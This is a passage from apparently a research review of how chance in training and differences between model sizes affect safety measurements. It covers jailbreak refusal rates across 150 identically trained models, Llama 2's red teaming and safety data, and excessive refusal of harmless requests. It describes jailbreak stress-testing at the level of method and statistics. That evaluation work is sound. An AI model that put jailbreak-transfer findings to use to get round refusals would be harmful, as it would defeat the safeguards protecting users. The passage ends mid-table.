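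The researchers trained models from 80 random seeds per condition and varied how many of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule. When 90% favoured it, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on the test sentences because they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see accuracy rise to 100% or fall to 0% with the larger model, depending on the seed. Even when all the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, some models learned the wrong one.

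### A worked example

If a share q of runs at some size succeeds, the average score is

mean = q × successful score + (1 − q) × failed score

Suppose that failed runs always score 0.05, and that successful runs score higher at each larger size:

| Size | Chance of success | Score of a successful run | Mean over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.275 |
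| Large | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The mean score falls and then rises as model size increases, although the scores of successful runs improve with each increase in size. If the score measures safety, medium-sized models are the least safe on average, but a medium-sized model from a successful run is safer than a small model from a successful run.

A developer who trains one model at each size would see one of several curves:

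| Curve | Example scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dip at the medium size | 0.7, 0.05, 0.9 | 34% |
| Sudden jump | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 32% |
| Smooth rise | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 14% |
| Peak at the medium size | 0.05, 0.8, 0.05 | 6% |
| Fall or flat line | 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 | 14% |

The curve changes direction in 40% of cases. Even if the chance of success rose steadily, from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7, the curve would still change direction in 32% of cases. Repeating the training would reveal the averages but would be expensive. In the original example, the developer would need about 33 runs at both the small and the medium size before the expected difference between their means reached two standard errors.

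### Chance in larger models

Larger models may be less subject to this kind of luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million. Ten successes out of ten don't rule out a substantial failure rate, since ten runs would all succeed 5% of the time even if about a quarter of all runs failed.

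The models learned such tasks suddenly, when their attention heads (the components that select which earlier tokens to use) acquired the right pattern. Copying the patterns from a model that had just learned a task into its previous checkpoint gave that checkpoint most of the ability. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired the patterns sooner on average, so fewer of them finished training without learning the task.

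The predictions of larger models also become more alike across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of Pythia models of the same size trained with five different seeds. Early in training, the predictions converged and then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Differences were greatest for rare words. If harmful requests are also rare in the training data, responses to them could vary more than average, but Fehlauer and colleagues did not test this.

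Larger models are not always more consistent, however. The larger BERT varied more than the smaller one, and only the six-layer grammar models split between 0% and 100%. In those models, extra capacity made each run apply its rule more consistently, but different runs still learned different rules.

The evidence for two clusters has important limits. Addition, counting and the grammar task are toy problems with clear right answers. The Qwen2.5 variants shared nearly all their pretrained weights, and replacing the upper layers may have affected how they learned, so they are an imperfect substitute for independent training runs. Zhao and colleagues did not measure a safety behaviour in any of their experiments.

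A safety score also averages many kinds of request, which could hide clusters. In the worked example, the score of one medium-sized run has a standard deviation of about 34 points. If a benchmark averaged 25 such skills and chance affected each independently, the standard deviation would fall to about 7 points. The whole score would vary more widely only if chance affected many kinds of request together, for instance by changing a model's general readiness to refuse.

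## Experiments that repeat training

Few researchers can afford to train the same model several times, and most of those who have done it measured capability rather than safety.

### Capability scores

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, for a total of ten runs per size. Each run had different starting weights and a different order of training text. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy generally rose with size and differed little between runs of the same size.

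Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were exceptions. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and their loss had spiked during training. A developer who trained a single model at this size would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of getting an unusual one. The developer could notice the spike in the training logs, but an outside tester who sees only the finished weights could not.

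Runs with similar average scores also disagreed on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of different runs and found only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, repeated pretraining at a more practical size. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They note that the standard deviation between runs is generally well below the 95% margin of error that comes from testing on a limited number of questions. Dividing that margin by 1.96 gives the standard error, which is a fairer comparison.

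| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Standard error from sampling questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

On this basis, the variation between runs exceeded sampling error on 5 of the 14 tests, all of which have more than 3,500 questions. This variation was still under one point on most tests.

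Fine-tuning can produce much larger differences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes models with 21 to 36 billion parameters fine-tuned to reason in Greek. One configuration, trained three times with different seeds, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The paper puts sampling error at ±3.4 points and calls the variation from training roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the ratio is closer to 2.5, though three runs can give only a rough estimate of the variation from training.

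The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. The low-scoring model got 36% on logic questions, against 54% and 56% for the other two, and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 3% and 10%. All three models reliably reasoned in Greek, so the same training made one behaviour consistent while another varied by chance. With this much variation, the researchers would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points.

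### From one checkpoint to the next

Developers can study randomness in training with less compute by comparing checkpoints from a single run, which they save anyway. The experiments in *Signal and Noise* covered twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Scores also varied within a run, by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints on ARC Challenge, a science test.

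Benchmarks with noisier scores across a run's final checkpoints also tended to vary more between separate runs (R² of 0.82 when the runs differed in starting weights and 0.86 when they differed in data order). One run can therefore help a developer find the noisy benchmarks, though the two kinds of variation may differ in size. The checkpoints of one run also share most of their history, so they cannot show that another run would have ended in a different cluster.

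Safety scores fluctuate during training too. In an exploratory run in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the unsafe rate at five successive checkpoints was 18.3%, 21.4%, 19.7%, 17.6% and 16.3%. If a developer stopped training one model size at the second checkpoint and another at the fifth, that difference alone could create a gap of about five percentage points.

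Some apparent changes between checkpoints come from the test rather than the model. *Phantom Gains* (2026) measured how refusal changed during training by giving stored checkpoints 50 harmful requests and sampling four answers to each. Three runs of the same test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. Only the second was statistically significant, and someone who had done only that run would have reported a loss of safety.

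### Safety after repeated fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much safety varies when only the fine-tuning seed changes (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of harmless instructions, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. After each of five passes through the data, they gave each model 440 harmful requests and recorded the share it fulfilled, which they call its harmfulness score.

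Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination and with every seed, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, five copies of the Llama model trained on the same data for four passes had scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

Random variation in sampled answers explains some of that range. With 440 prompts and a rate near 0.77, it adds a standard error of at most 2.0 points, so five tests of one unchanged model would span at most about 4.7 points on average. Noise at that upper limit would produce a nine-point range about 1% of the time. But the observed range was the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and training length at the same temperature, and the same noise would produce at least one such range among 20 about a fifth of the time. The nine points are therefore better read as the upper end of the seed's effect than as its typical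 size.

Other fine-tuning experiments suggest that refusals of harmless requests vary more between seeds than unsafe answers do. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with two seeds under three recipes and compared the copies after each pass through the data. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests but 8.0 points for refusals of harmless ones.

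Such differences matter less when the effect under study is larger. In *DACE* (2026), the main safety differences between two training methods were 10 to 100 times the spread across three seeds. But the researchers repeated only the runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained the 14-billion version once. They could attribute the main safety differences at 7 billion parameters to the training methods, but any difference between the two sizes could still be due to chance.

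Small effects are much less reliable. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to answer in a particular style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points across three seeds. The direction was the same each time, but the increases varied by more than the smallest one.

Researchers can also hide this variation by pooling the test scores from all their runs, which treats scores from the same model as independent observations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misbehaviour after reinforcement learning, warns that pooling can understate variation between runs. The study therefore also reduces each run to a single score and compares four or five runs per condition. With so few runs, the p-value cannot fall below 0.008, even when every run in one condition scores higher than every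 run in the other.

Many safety studies skip repeat training runs because of their cost. Retraining all seven models in *SHARD* (2026) was too expensive, so the researchers resampled answers from the finished models. The paper acknowledges that resampling measures sampling noise and cannot replace retraining.

### The study of 150 models

All these safety experiments started from a model that was already pretrained and repeated only later training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* repeated pretraining too, to test whether a second model with the same pretraining data and safety training would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals.

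They started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models pretrained on different bodies of text. They call each body of text, with its filtering and mixing choices, a data recipe. For each of 25 recipes, they took three models with 1 billion parameters whose pretraining had differed only in the seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the data.

The researchers then gave each of the 75 models the same post-training twice. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and then direct preference optimisation. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples. The result was 150 models:

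25 data recipes × 3 pretraining seeds × 2 post-training seeds = 150

Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, giving about 9.6 million answers in total. A judge model, WildGuard, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers to that prompt that were not refusals.

The average of these rates over all prompts measures how often a model fails to refuse, and the prompt-by-prompt correlation between two models' rates measures whether they fail on the same prompts.

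### Which prompts a model fails on

Twenty answers give only an estimate of a prompt's true rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with a formula from 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of model a × reliability of model b)

To find a model's reliability, they split its 20 answers to each prompt into two halves and correlated the halves' rates. If that correlation is r, the reliability of all 20 answers is 2r/(1 + r), so r = 0.90 gives 0.947. In one typical pair of models from the same pretraining run, the observed correlation was 0.933. Dividing by 0.947 raises it to 0.985.

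| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Changing the order of the post-training examples made almost no difference to which prompts worked. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new data recipe lowered it by another 0.032. The researchers had predicted that the data recipe would matter at least as much as the run, but on average it mattered less. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order by correlation in all 25 data recipes.

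Even the lowest correlation in the table is high, partly because some prompts work on nearly every model and others on almost none. For 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate the general strength of the prompt's template and the general difficulty of its request. After they subtracted both, the correlation was 0.946 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.421 for different runs with the same data, and 0.365 for runs with different data. Chance in pretraining therefore had a large effect on which combinations of template and request a model failed to refuse.

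A faulty judge could have exaggerated the contrast, because models from the same run write similar answers, which would lead the judge to make the same mistakes. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. On these answers, the correlation between models was higher within a run than across runs, by 0.156 using the human labels and by 0.203 using the judge's. The difference remains with human labels, although its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

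Weaknesses that testers find in one model of a family transfer imperfectly to another. A prompt that worked at least nine times in ten on one model did so 75.0% of the time on another model from the same pretraining run, and 60.9% of the time on a model from a different run with the same data. The most successful of 91 prompt templates stayed the most successful in 67% of model pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

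If a tester develops a set of prompts on a family's 12-billion-parameter model and then uses it on every size, that model may look worst because the tester chose prompts that work on it. In the 150-model study, the researchers took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another run with the same data. The second model's rate of failing to refuse was about 7% lower in relative terms, even after the researchers corrected for prompts selected because of lucky answers. The two models had the same size and recipe, so a difference in size or recipe could not have caused this drop.

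### Running the same seed again

The researchers pretrained one of the 1-billion-parameter models twice more to test whether the same seed would produce the same model. They kept the original seed, starting weights and data order, but used their own hardware and software.

After post-training, models from these same-seed reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other and with models from the original run. The correlation was 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds, and 0.985 for models from the same pretraining run. Repeating the seed therefore raised the correlation only about a sixth as much as sharing a pretraining run did.

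The likely cause is tiny rounding differences in graphics processors, as with the answers that varied at temperature 0. In a separate test of three runs with the same seed, the weights differed after the first training step. Such differences grow over a full run. By the end of training, the weights of one rerun with the same seed were almost as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed (94% of the distance).

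The researchers also trained models that shared only their starting weights or only their data order with another run. Neither kind of sharing detectably increased the correlation. A developer who retrained a released model with the same code, data and seed might still get a different pattern of refusals.

Post-training was far more repeatable. When the researchers post-trained twelve models a second time with the same seeds, the corrected correlation between old and new versions was 0.9999, and refusal rates on each source of prompts changed by at most 2.23 points. Most of the chance variation in where an assistant fails therefore comes from the pretrained model, even though safety training happens later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) addresses a related question by changing only the last part of the pretraining data.

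### How often a model fails

Overall non-refusal rates follow a different pattern. The researchers corrected each model's average rate for the judge's errors, then divided the variance among the 150 models into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

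The data recipe had the largest estimated share here, at half, although it had little effect on which prompts worked. The two kinds of chance together made up the other half. The intervals are too wide to rank the three sources with confidence, and the ranking also depends on the judge. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the pretraining run had the largest share (49%) and the data recipe the smallest (23%).

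Three pretraining runs on the study's main data recipe had similar non-refusal rates of 48.4%, 48.8% and 49.4%, averaged over four post-training seeds. But models from different runs in this group correlated at only 0.814, so they were failing on noticeably different prompts, which a tester who saw only the averages would miss.

The same three runs differed much more on harmless requests, answering 60.5%, 71.8% and 67.9% of them. Across all 150 models, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance in answers to harmless requests and the data recipe for 12%. These results and the eight-point difference between seeds in *Safety for Whom?* suggest that excessive refusal is especially sensitive to chance. A middle-sized model that refuses too many harmless requests may simply be the result of an unlucky run.

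### How large a gap chance can produce

The variance estimates also show how far a single model is likely to be from the average for its data recipe. On the judge's uncorrected scale, the standard deviation was 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. Sampling the answers added only 0.15 points, because each model gave about 64,000 of them. Combining the three gives the standard error of one model:

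√(2.7² + 2.1² + 0.15²) ≈ 3.4 points

The researchers give 3.44 from unrounded figures. If two recipes produce equally safe models on average and a tester has one model from each, the difference between them has a standard error of

√2 × 3.44 ≈ 4.9 points

A gap would have to exceed 1.96 times this amount, or about 9.5 points, to be larger than the gaps chance produces 95% of the time. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies the same rule to speech models. To meet it, two single runs must differ by 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2).

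Comparing single models often gave the wrong ranking of data recipes. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model each, the result reversed the order of the recipes' six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. For pairs whose averages were at least 2 points apart, the figure was 14.8%.

Gemma 3's unsafe rate rose by 6.9 points between 4 and 12 billion parameters. If single Gemma models varied by 3.44 points, this rise would be about 1.4 standard errors, after including the sampling error in the test. But the 3.44 figure is probably too large for that comparison, because WildGuard counted many refusals as failures. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, and correcting with human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. If the correction shrinks every model's score by the same proportion, the standard error of one model falls to about 1.8 points and the threshold to about 5. Gemma's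 rise would then be about 2.5 standard errors.

Both figures are only rough guides, because the two tests use different prompts and a model that gives few unsafe answers has less room to vary.

Repeating the cheap part of training helps only a little. With b pretraining runs and p post-training seeds for each, the standard error is

√(2.7²/b + 2.1²/(b × p))

One pretraining run with four post-training seeds leaves an uncertainty of 2.93 points, while three pretraining runs with one seed each leave 1.99. Reducing the uncertainty to 1 point would take about 12 pretraining runs. In the study, pretraining one model with 1 billion parameters took about 745 hours of processor time on Nvidia H200 chips, while post-training took roughly 30. Each of the ten 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues took about 15,000 hours on the older A100 chip.

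### Several models at each of three sizes

The most direct evidence on model families comes from a smaller part of the 150-model project. For one data recipe, the researchers took three pretraining runs at each of three sizes and post-trained every run with four seeds, giving twelve models per size.

| Parameters | Average non-refusal rate | Lowest of twelve | Highest of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
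| 150 million | 78.4% | 74.6% | 80.5% |
| 300 million | 70.3% | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| 1 billion | 49.1% | 46.2% | 51.9% |

The average improves steadily with size, but the ranges of the two smaller sizes overlap. If a developer happened to release the safest 150-million model and the least safe 300-million one, the family would appear to get worse by 2.9 points and then much better. Someone who saw only those three models might wrongly attribute this pattern to their size or data.

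If the scores at each size followed a normal distribution with the spread that these ranges suggest, such a reversal would happen in roughly 4% of families. The true figure could be higher, because the twelve models at each size come from only three pretraining runs and may not show the full spread. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the improvement between 300 million and 1 billion parameters, since the worst 1-billion-parameter model refused more often than the best 300-million-parameter one. However, some of the smaller models come from runs that continued past the chosen checkpoint, so they may not have reached the same stage of training.

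### A change of safety data

The finding that the pretraining run matters more than the data recipe applies only while post-training stays the same. The researchers also replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with an equal number from other public sources, changing nothing else. The average non-refusal rate, as scored by the judge, fell from 49% to 25% on the main data recipe, and from 52% to 36% and 52% to 38% on two others.

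These drops of 14 to 24 points are well above the 9.5-point threshold for comparing two single models. They are also differences between averages of several models, which vary less than single models do. The new examples also changed which prompts worked. Models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558 across the two sets of safety data, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. If a developer uses different safety data for different model sizes, the effect could easily exceed the variation due to chance.

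Much of the change in which prompts worked may reflect overlap between the training and test data. Some of the original safety examples came from the same project as 2,000 of the test prompts, although the researchers had removed test prompts that closely matched the training data. The correlation across the two sets of safety data was 0.390 on those 2,000 prompts and 0.821 on the rest.

### Larger models

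The largest models in the 150-model study had 1 billion parameters, and all came from one series of pretraining runs. No one has tested whether the study's figures apply to larger models. The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained had stable capability scores but no safety training, so they provide no evidence about refusals.

The three smaller sizes also show no consistent trend that would support extrapolating to larger models. The researchers had predicted that sharing a pretraining run would matter less as models grew. With WildGuard as the judge, sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. With Qwen3Guard, the increases were 0.112, 0.140 and 0.147, growing with model size. The spread can also change with the amount of training data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, the number of repeated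 runs needed for a reliable comparison changed by more than a factor of two when the training audio grew from 460 to 960 hours. The 9.5-point threshold is therefore a reason to be cautious about single models at 12 or 27 billion parameters, but it does not estimate how much they vary.

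## Developers' reports on how each size was trained

Technical reports show that developers often train the sizes of a family differently, giving the largest model the fullest training and using its answers to train the smaller ones. These differences may matter for safety behaviour because safety data had a large effect in the 150-model study.

### How Meta trained Llama 2

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of four Meta models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Meta pretrained all four on 2 trillion tokens of the same data mix, then fine-tuned them on 27,540 written examples and refined them over five rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

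Up to the fourth round, Meta used rejection sampling. The 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and Meta trained every size on the best one. For the three smaller sizes, which generated no answers of their own, this was a form of distillation. After the fourth round, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a model step by step to earn higher scores.

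| | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Peak learning rate in pretraining | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Grouped-query attention (saves memory) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power per processor in pretraining | 400 W | 400 W | 350 W | 400 W |
| Source of the selected answers | 70B | 70B | 70B | Itself |
| Peak learning rate for reward models | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
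| Drift penalty in PPO (β) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Amount of safety data | Family total only | Family total only | Family total only | Family total only |

The drift penalty enters the quantity that PPO tries to increase:

reward = reward model's score − β × drift from the original model

Halving β halves the cost of the same drift, so the two larger models had more freedom to change.

Rejection sampling can teach a model to refuse more often. If the 70B model refuses a harmful request one time in five, a sample of ten answers has an 89% chance of including at least one refusal (1 − 0.8^10). If the reward model scores that refusal highest, every size trains on it. If the 70B model never refuses the request, no size learns to refuse it from these samples. The sizes might therefore fail to refuse some of the same requests, but Touvron and colleagues left the effects of this distillation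 to future work.

### The 34-billion-parameter model

Meta released three of the four sizes and held back the 34-billion-parameter model. To compare the safety of all four, Meta had people rate the chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Three raters judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it broke the safety rules. The 34B model's answers broke them on 4.45% of prompts. The rates for the other sizes appear only in a bar chart, where the 34B model is clearly the worst of the four.

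With 1,974 prompts, a rate of 4.45% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Another model in the family would need a rate of about 3.2% or lower for the difference to exceed two standard errors. Even the 34B model's rate was low in absolute terms and close to the 3.88% for Falcon, a competing open model.

Automatic tests rank the sizes differently:

| | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
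| Toxic text before post-training | 21.25% | 26.10% | 21.19% | 24.60% |
| Toxic text after post-training | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| True and informative answers before post-training | 33.3% | 41.9% | 43.5% | 50.2% |
| True and informative answers after post-training | 57.0% | 62.2% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Mathematics score before post-training | 14.6 | 28.7 | 24.2 | 35.2 |

After post-training, the 34B model had the highest score on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, but its lead over the 70B model was only about 1.3 standard errors. Before post-training, it scored lower in mathematics than the 13B model, by more than sampling error could explain. On most of the other capability tests, it scored between the 13B and 70B models, as expected.

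Before any safety training, the toxicity scores rise, fall and rise again as model size increases. Even if the test had only 1,000 independent prompts, the drop from 13 to 34 billion parameters would be 2.6 standard errors. Touvron and colleagues suggest that a larger or different pretraining dataset may have made the 13B and 70B models more toxic. This could explain a change from the first Llama generation, but not the differences within Llama 2, because all four sizes trained on the same data mix and number of tokens.

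Meta said it delayed the 34B model because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". More than 350 red teamers tried to provoke harmful answers before release, and Meta trained later versions on the failures they found. Repeated rounds of this work cut successful attacks on the 7B model from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

Touvron and colleagues don't explain the 34B model's higher violation rate, say whether it contributed to the delay, or report how much red teaming each size received. The table of training settings shows no obvious cause. The 34B model had the same pretraining settings and drift penalty as the 70B model, but its selected answers came from the same source as those of the two smaller models. No other size had this combination, but there is no evidence that it mattered.

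Of the listed items, only the processor power of 350 watts is unique to the 34B model. Meta used two computing clusters with different networks and power limits, and one had a limit of 350 watts. The 34B model also took about 24% more processor time per parameter than the 70B model. Neither fact explains its safety score. In the 150-model study, even a rerun with the same seed produced a noticeably different pattern of refusals on other hardware, so a change of cluster would at most add random variation.

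### Distillation in later families

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta pretrained its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta continued its practice of using the largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation over several rounds.

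The name Llama 3 also covers several releases. Meta published 8- and 70-billion-parameter models in April 2024. In July it released new versions of both, along with the 405-billion-parameter model, as Llama 3.1. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter models came later, as Llama 3.2. A survey that plots these models on one curve compares releases as well as sizes.

Technical reports and model cards from Meta, Google and Alibaba describe further differences between sizes:

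| Family | Pretraining tokens | Use of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Up to 9 trillion for 1B and 3B | Meta cut both down from Llama 3.1 8B, then distilled from the 8B and 70B models |
| Gemma 2 | 2 trillion (2B), 8 trillion (9B), 13 trillion (27B) | Google distilled the 2B and 9B models in pretraining, but not the 27B |
| Gemma 3 | 2 trillion (1B), 4 trillion (4B), 12 trillion (12B), 14 trillion (27B) | Google distilled all four sizes |
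| Qwen3 | About 36 trillion | Alibaba gave the 32B and 235B models full reinforcement learning and distilled the smaller ones |

In pretraining, distillation usually means training the small model to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than a finished answer, because they also show which other tokens the larger model was likely to produce.

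In Gemma 3, the main example of an irregular family, the unsafe rate rose most between 4 and 12 billion parameters, where the amount of pretraining data also tripled. Between 12 and 27 billion, the rate barely changed and the data grew by only a sixth. Parameter count was therefore not the only thing that changed between sizes, but this doesn't show that the extra data made the model less safe.

Qwen3's 14B model learned mainly from larger models' outputs, while its 32B model was itself trained with reinforcement learning. A difference in behaviour between the two could therefore come from either the training method or the size.

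### The amount of safety data

Meta tested the effect of the amount of safety data by training six versions of a Llama 2 model. All six received about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, plus between 0% and 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data grew, the average safety score rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed level. The models also refused harmless requests more often.

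The change could be abrupt on a single prompt. When asked for comedy roast jokes, the versions trained with up to 10% of the safety data wrote insults. The version trained with 25% first declined and then offered milder jokes, and those trained with 50% and 100% only declined. The safety score for this prompt rose from 0.18 at 10% to 0.91 at 25%.

Meta's own reward models produced these scores and were trained on similar data, so the scores may exaggerate the improvement. The experiment still shows that a developer could create a large difference between two sizes by giving them different amounts of safety data. Touvron and colleagues describe Llama 2's safety data only for the family as a whole.

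Even the same procedure can give each size different training data. In one step of Llama 2's safety training, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a harmful prompt. It then trained the model to give the resulting answer without the instruction, but only if the safety reward model scored that answer above the model's original answer. If two sizes go through this step separately, they generate different answers, and different ones pass the filter.

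### The last 1% of pretraining

A difference late in pretraining can also change a model's refusals, even if a test before the final stage of training doesn't detect it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* describes an experiment that started from a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, which had seen about 49 billion tokens. The researchers made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total.

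Each copy received a different kind of text in this final window. Two received general web text with different filtering, and the others received mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them.

All six copies then went through identical post-training. Supervised fine-tuning first taught them to refuse harmful requests, after which the other copies' refusal rates were statistically indistinguishable from the safety-text copy's. Direct preference optimisation, using comparisons that rewarded helpful answers, then made every copy refuse less often, but by different amounts. The table compares the copy trained on ordinary web text with the one trained on safety text.

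| Set of harmful requests | Fall in refusal rate after web text | Fall in refusal rate after safety text |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

On average, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests before preference optimisation and about 57% afterwards. The safety-text copy fell from 88.2% to about 64%. A developer who compared the two after supervised fine-tuning but before preference optimisation would have considered them about equally cautious.

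The order of the text also mattered. The researchers trained two more copies on safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The refusal rate fell by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first, so training on the safety text was not enough to protect refusals.

The same contrast appeared in two other settings. When the researchers replaced preference optimisation with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, refusal fell by 6.1 points in the safety-text copy and 16.9 in the web-text copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. In a Pythia model of similar size, preference optimisation reduced refusal by 10.5 points in the safety-text copy and 25.3 in the web-text copy.

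The writing about AI behaviour contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, which suggests that the safety text did not simply teach the model phrases for refusing. The researchers did not identify the mechanism, but they found that preference optimisation changed the weights of the two main copies by almost the same amount, so the safety-text copy did not keep its refusals merely by changing less.

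The safety-text copy's higher refusal rate did not clearly make it safer. It also refused harmless requests more often, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

In the main comparison, each final window was trained only once and the three seeds varied only the later stages, so luck in the final window could account for part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the Pythia experiment gave similar results, as did a rebuilt safety-text copy trained on its text once instead of about 2.3 times.

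The effect faded when the final window was a smaller share of training. The average protection was 9.1 points when the window was 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% (with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds), and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. These averages include some test prompts that the table leaves out because they overlapped with the safety text's sources. A shorter window at the original starting point still had a clear effect at 0.1%, so it is uncertain how small the window must be before protection disappears.

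This matters for families whose sizes train on different amounts of data. If Google had ended Gemma 3's pretraining with the same 20 billion tokens of special text at every size, that text would have equalled 1% of the 1B model's data but only 0.14% of the 27B model's. If the share of training matters in larger models as it did in this experiment, the text would affect the smallest model most. The experiment used only 1-billion-parameter models, so it did not test whether the share matters in larger ones.

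*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares two sizes, though on mathematics rather than safety. Meta added training questions from two mathematics benchmarks to the final phase of pretraining, when the learning rate falls towards zero. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. Meta suggests that the larger model could already reason well enough without these examples. The same change to training can therefore widen or narrow the gap between sizes.

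### Generation or size in Qwen models

If training recipes matter this much, models from the same generation might resemble each other more than models of similar size do. The reversal between Google's Gemini Pro and Flash from one generation to the next suggested this. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) makes a similar argument about the internal workings of Alibaba's Qwen models.

They studied the signal that decides how an answer begins, for example with "No" or "Yes". Each layer of a model contains a feed-forward block, which adds its own contribution to the signal from earlier layers. The researchers compared the two at the last layer:

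ratio = strength of the block's contribution / strength of the signal already present

A high ratio means the model is still forming much of the decision at the end. As an indicator of resistance to sycophancy, they also measured how strongly the model's internal signal separated cases where the model should agree with the user from cases where it should not.

| Model | Generation | Ratio | Separation |
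|---|---|---|---|
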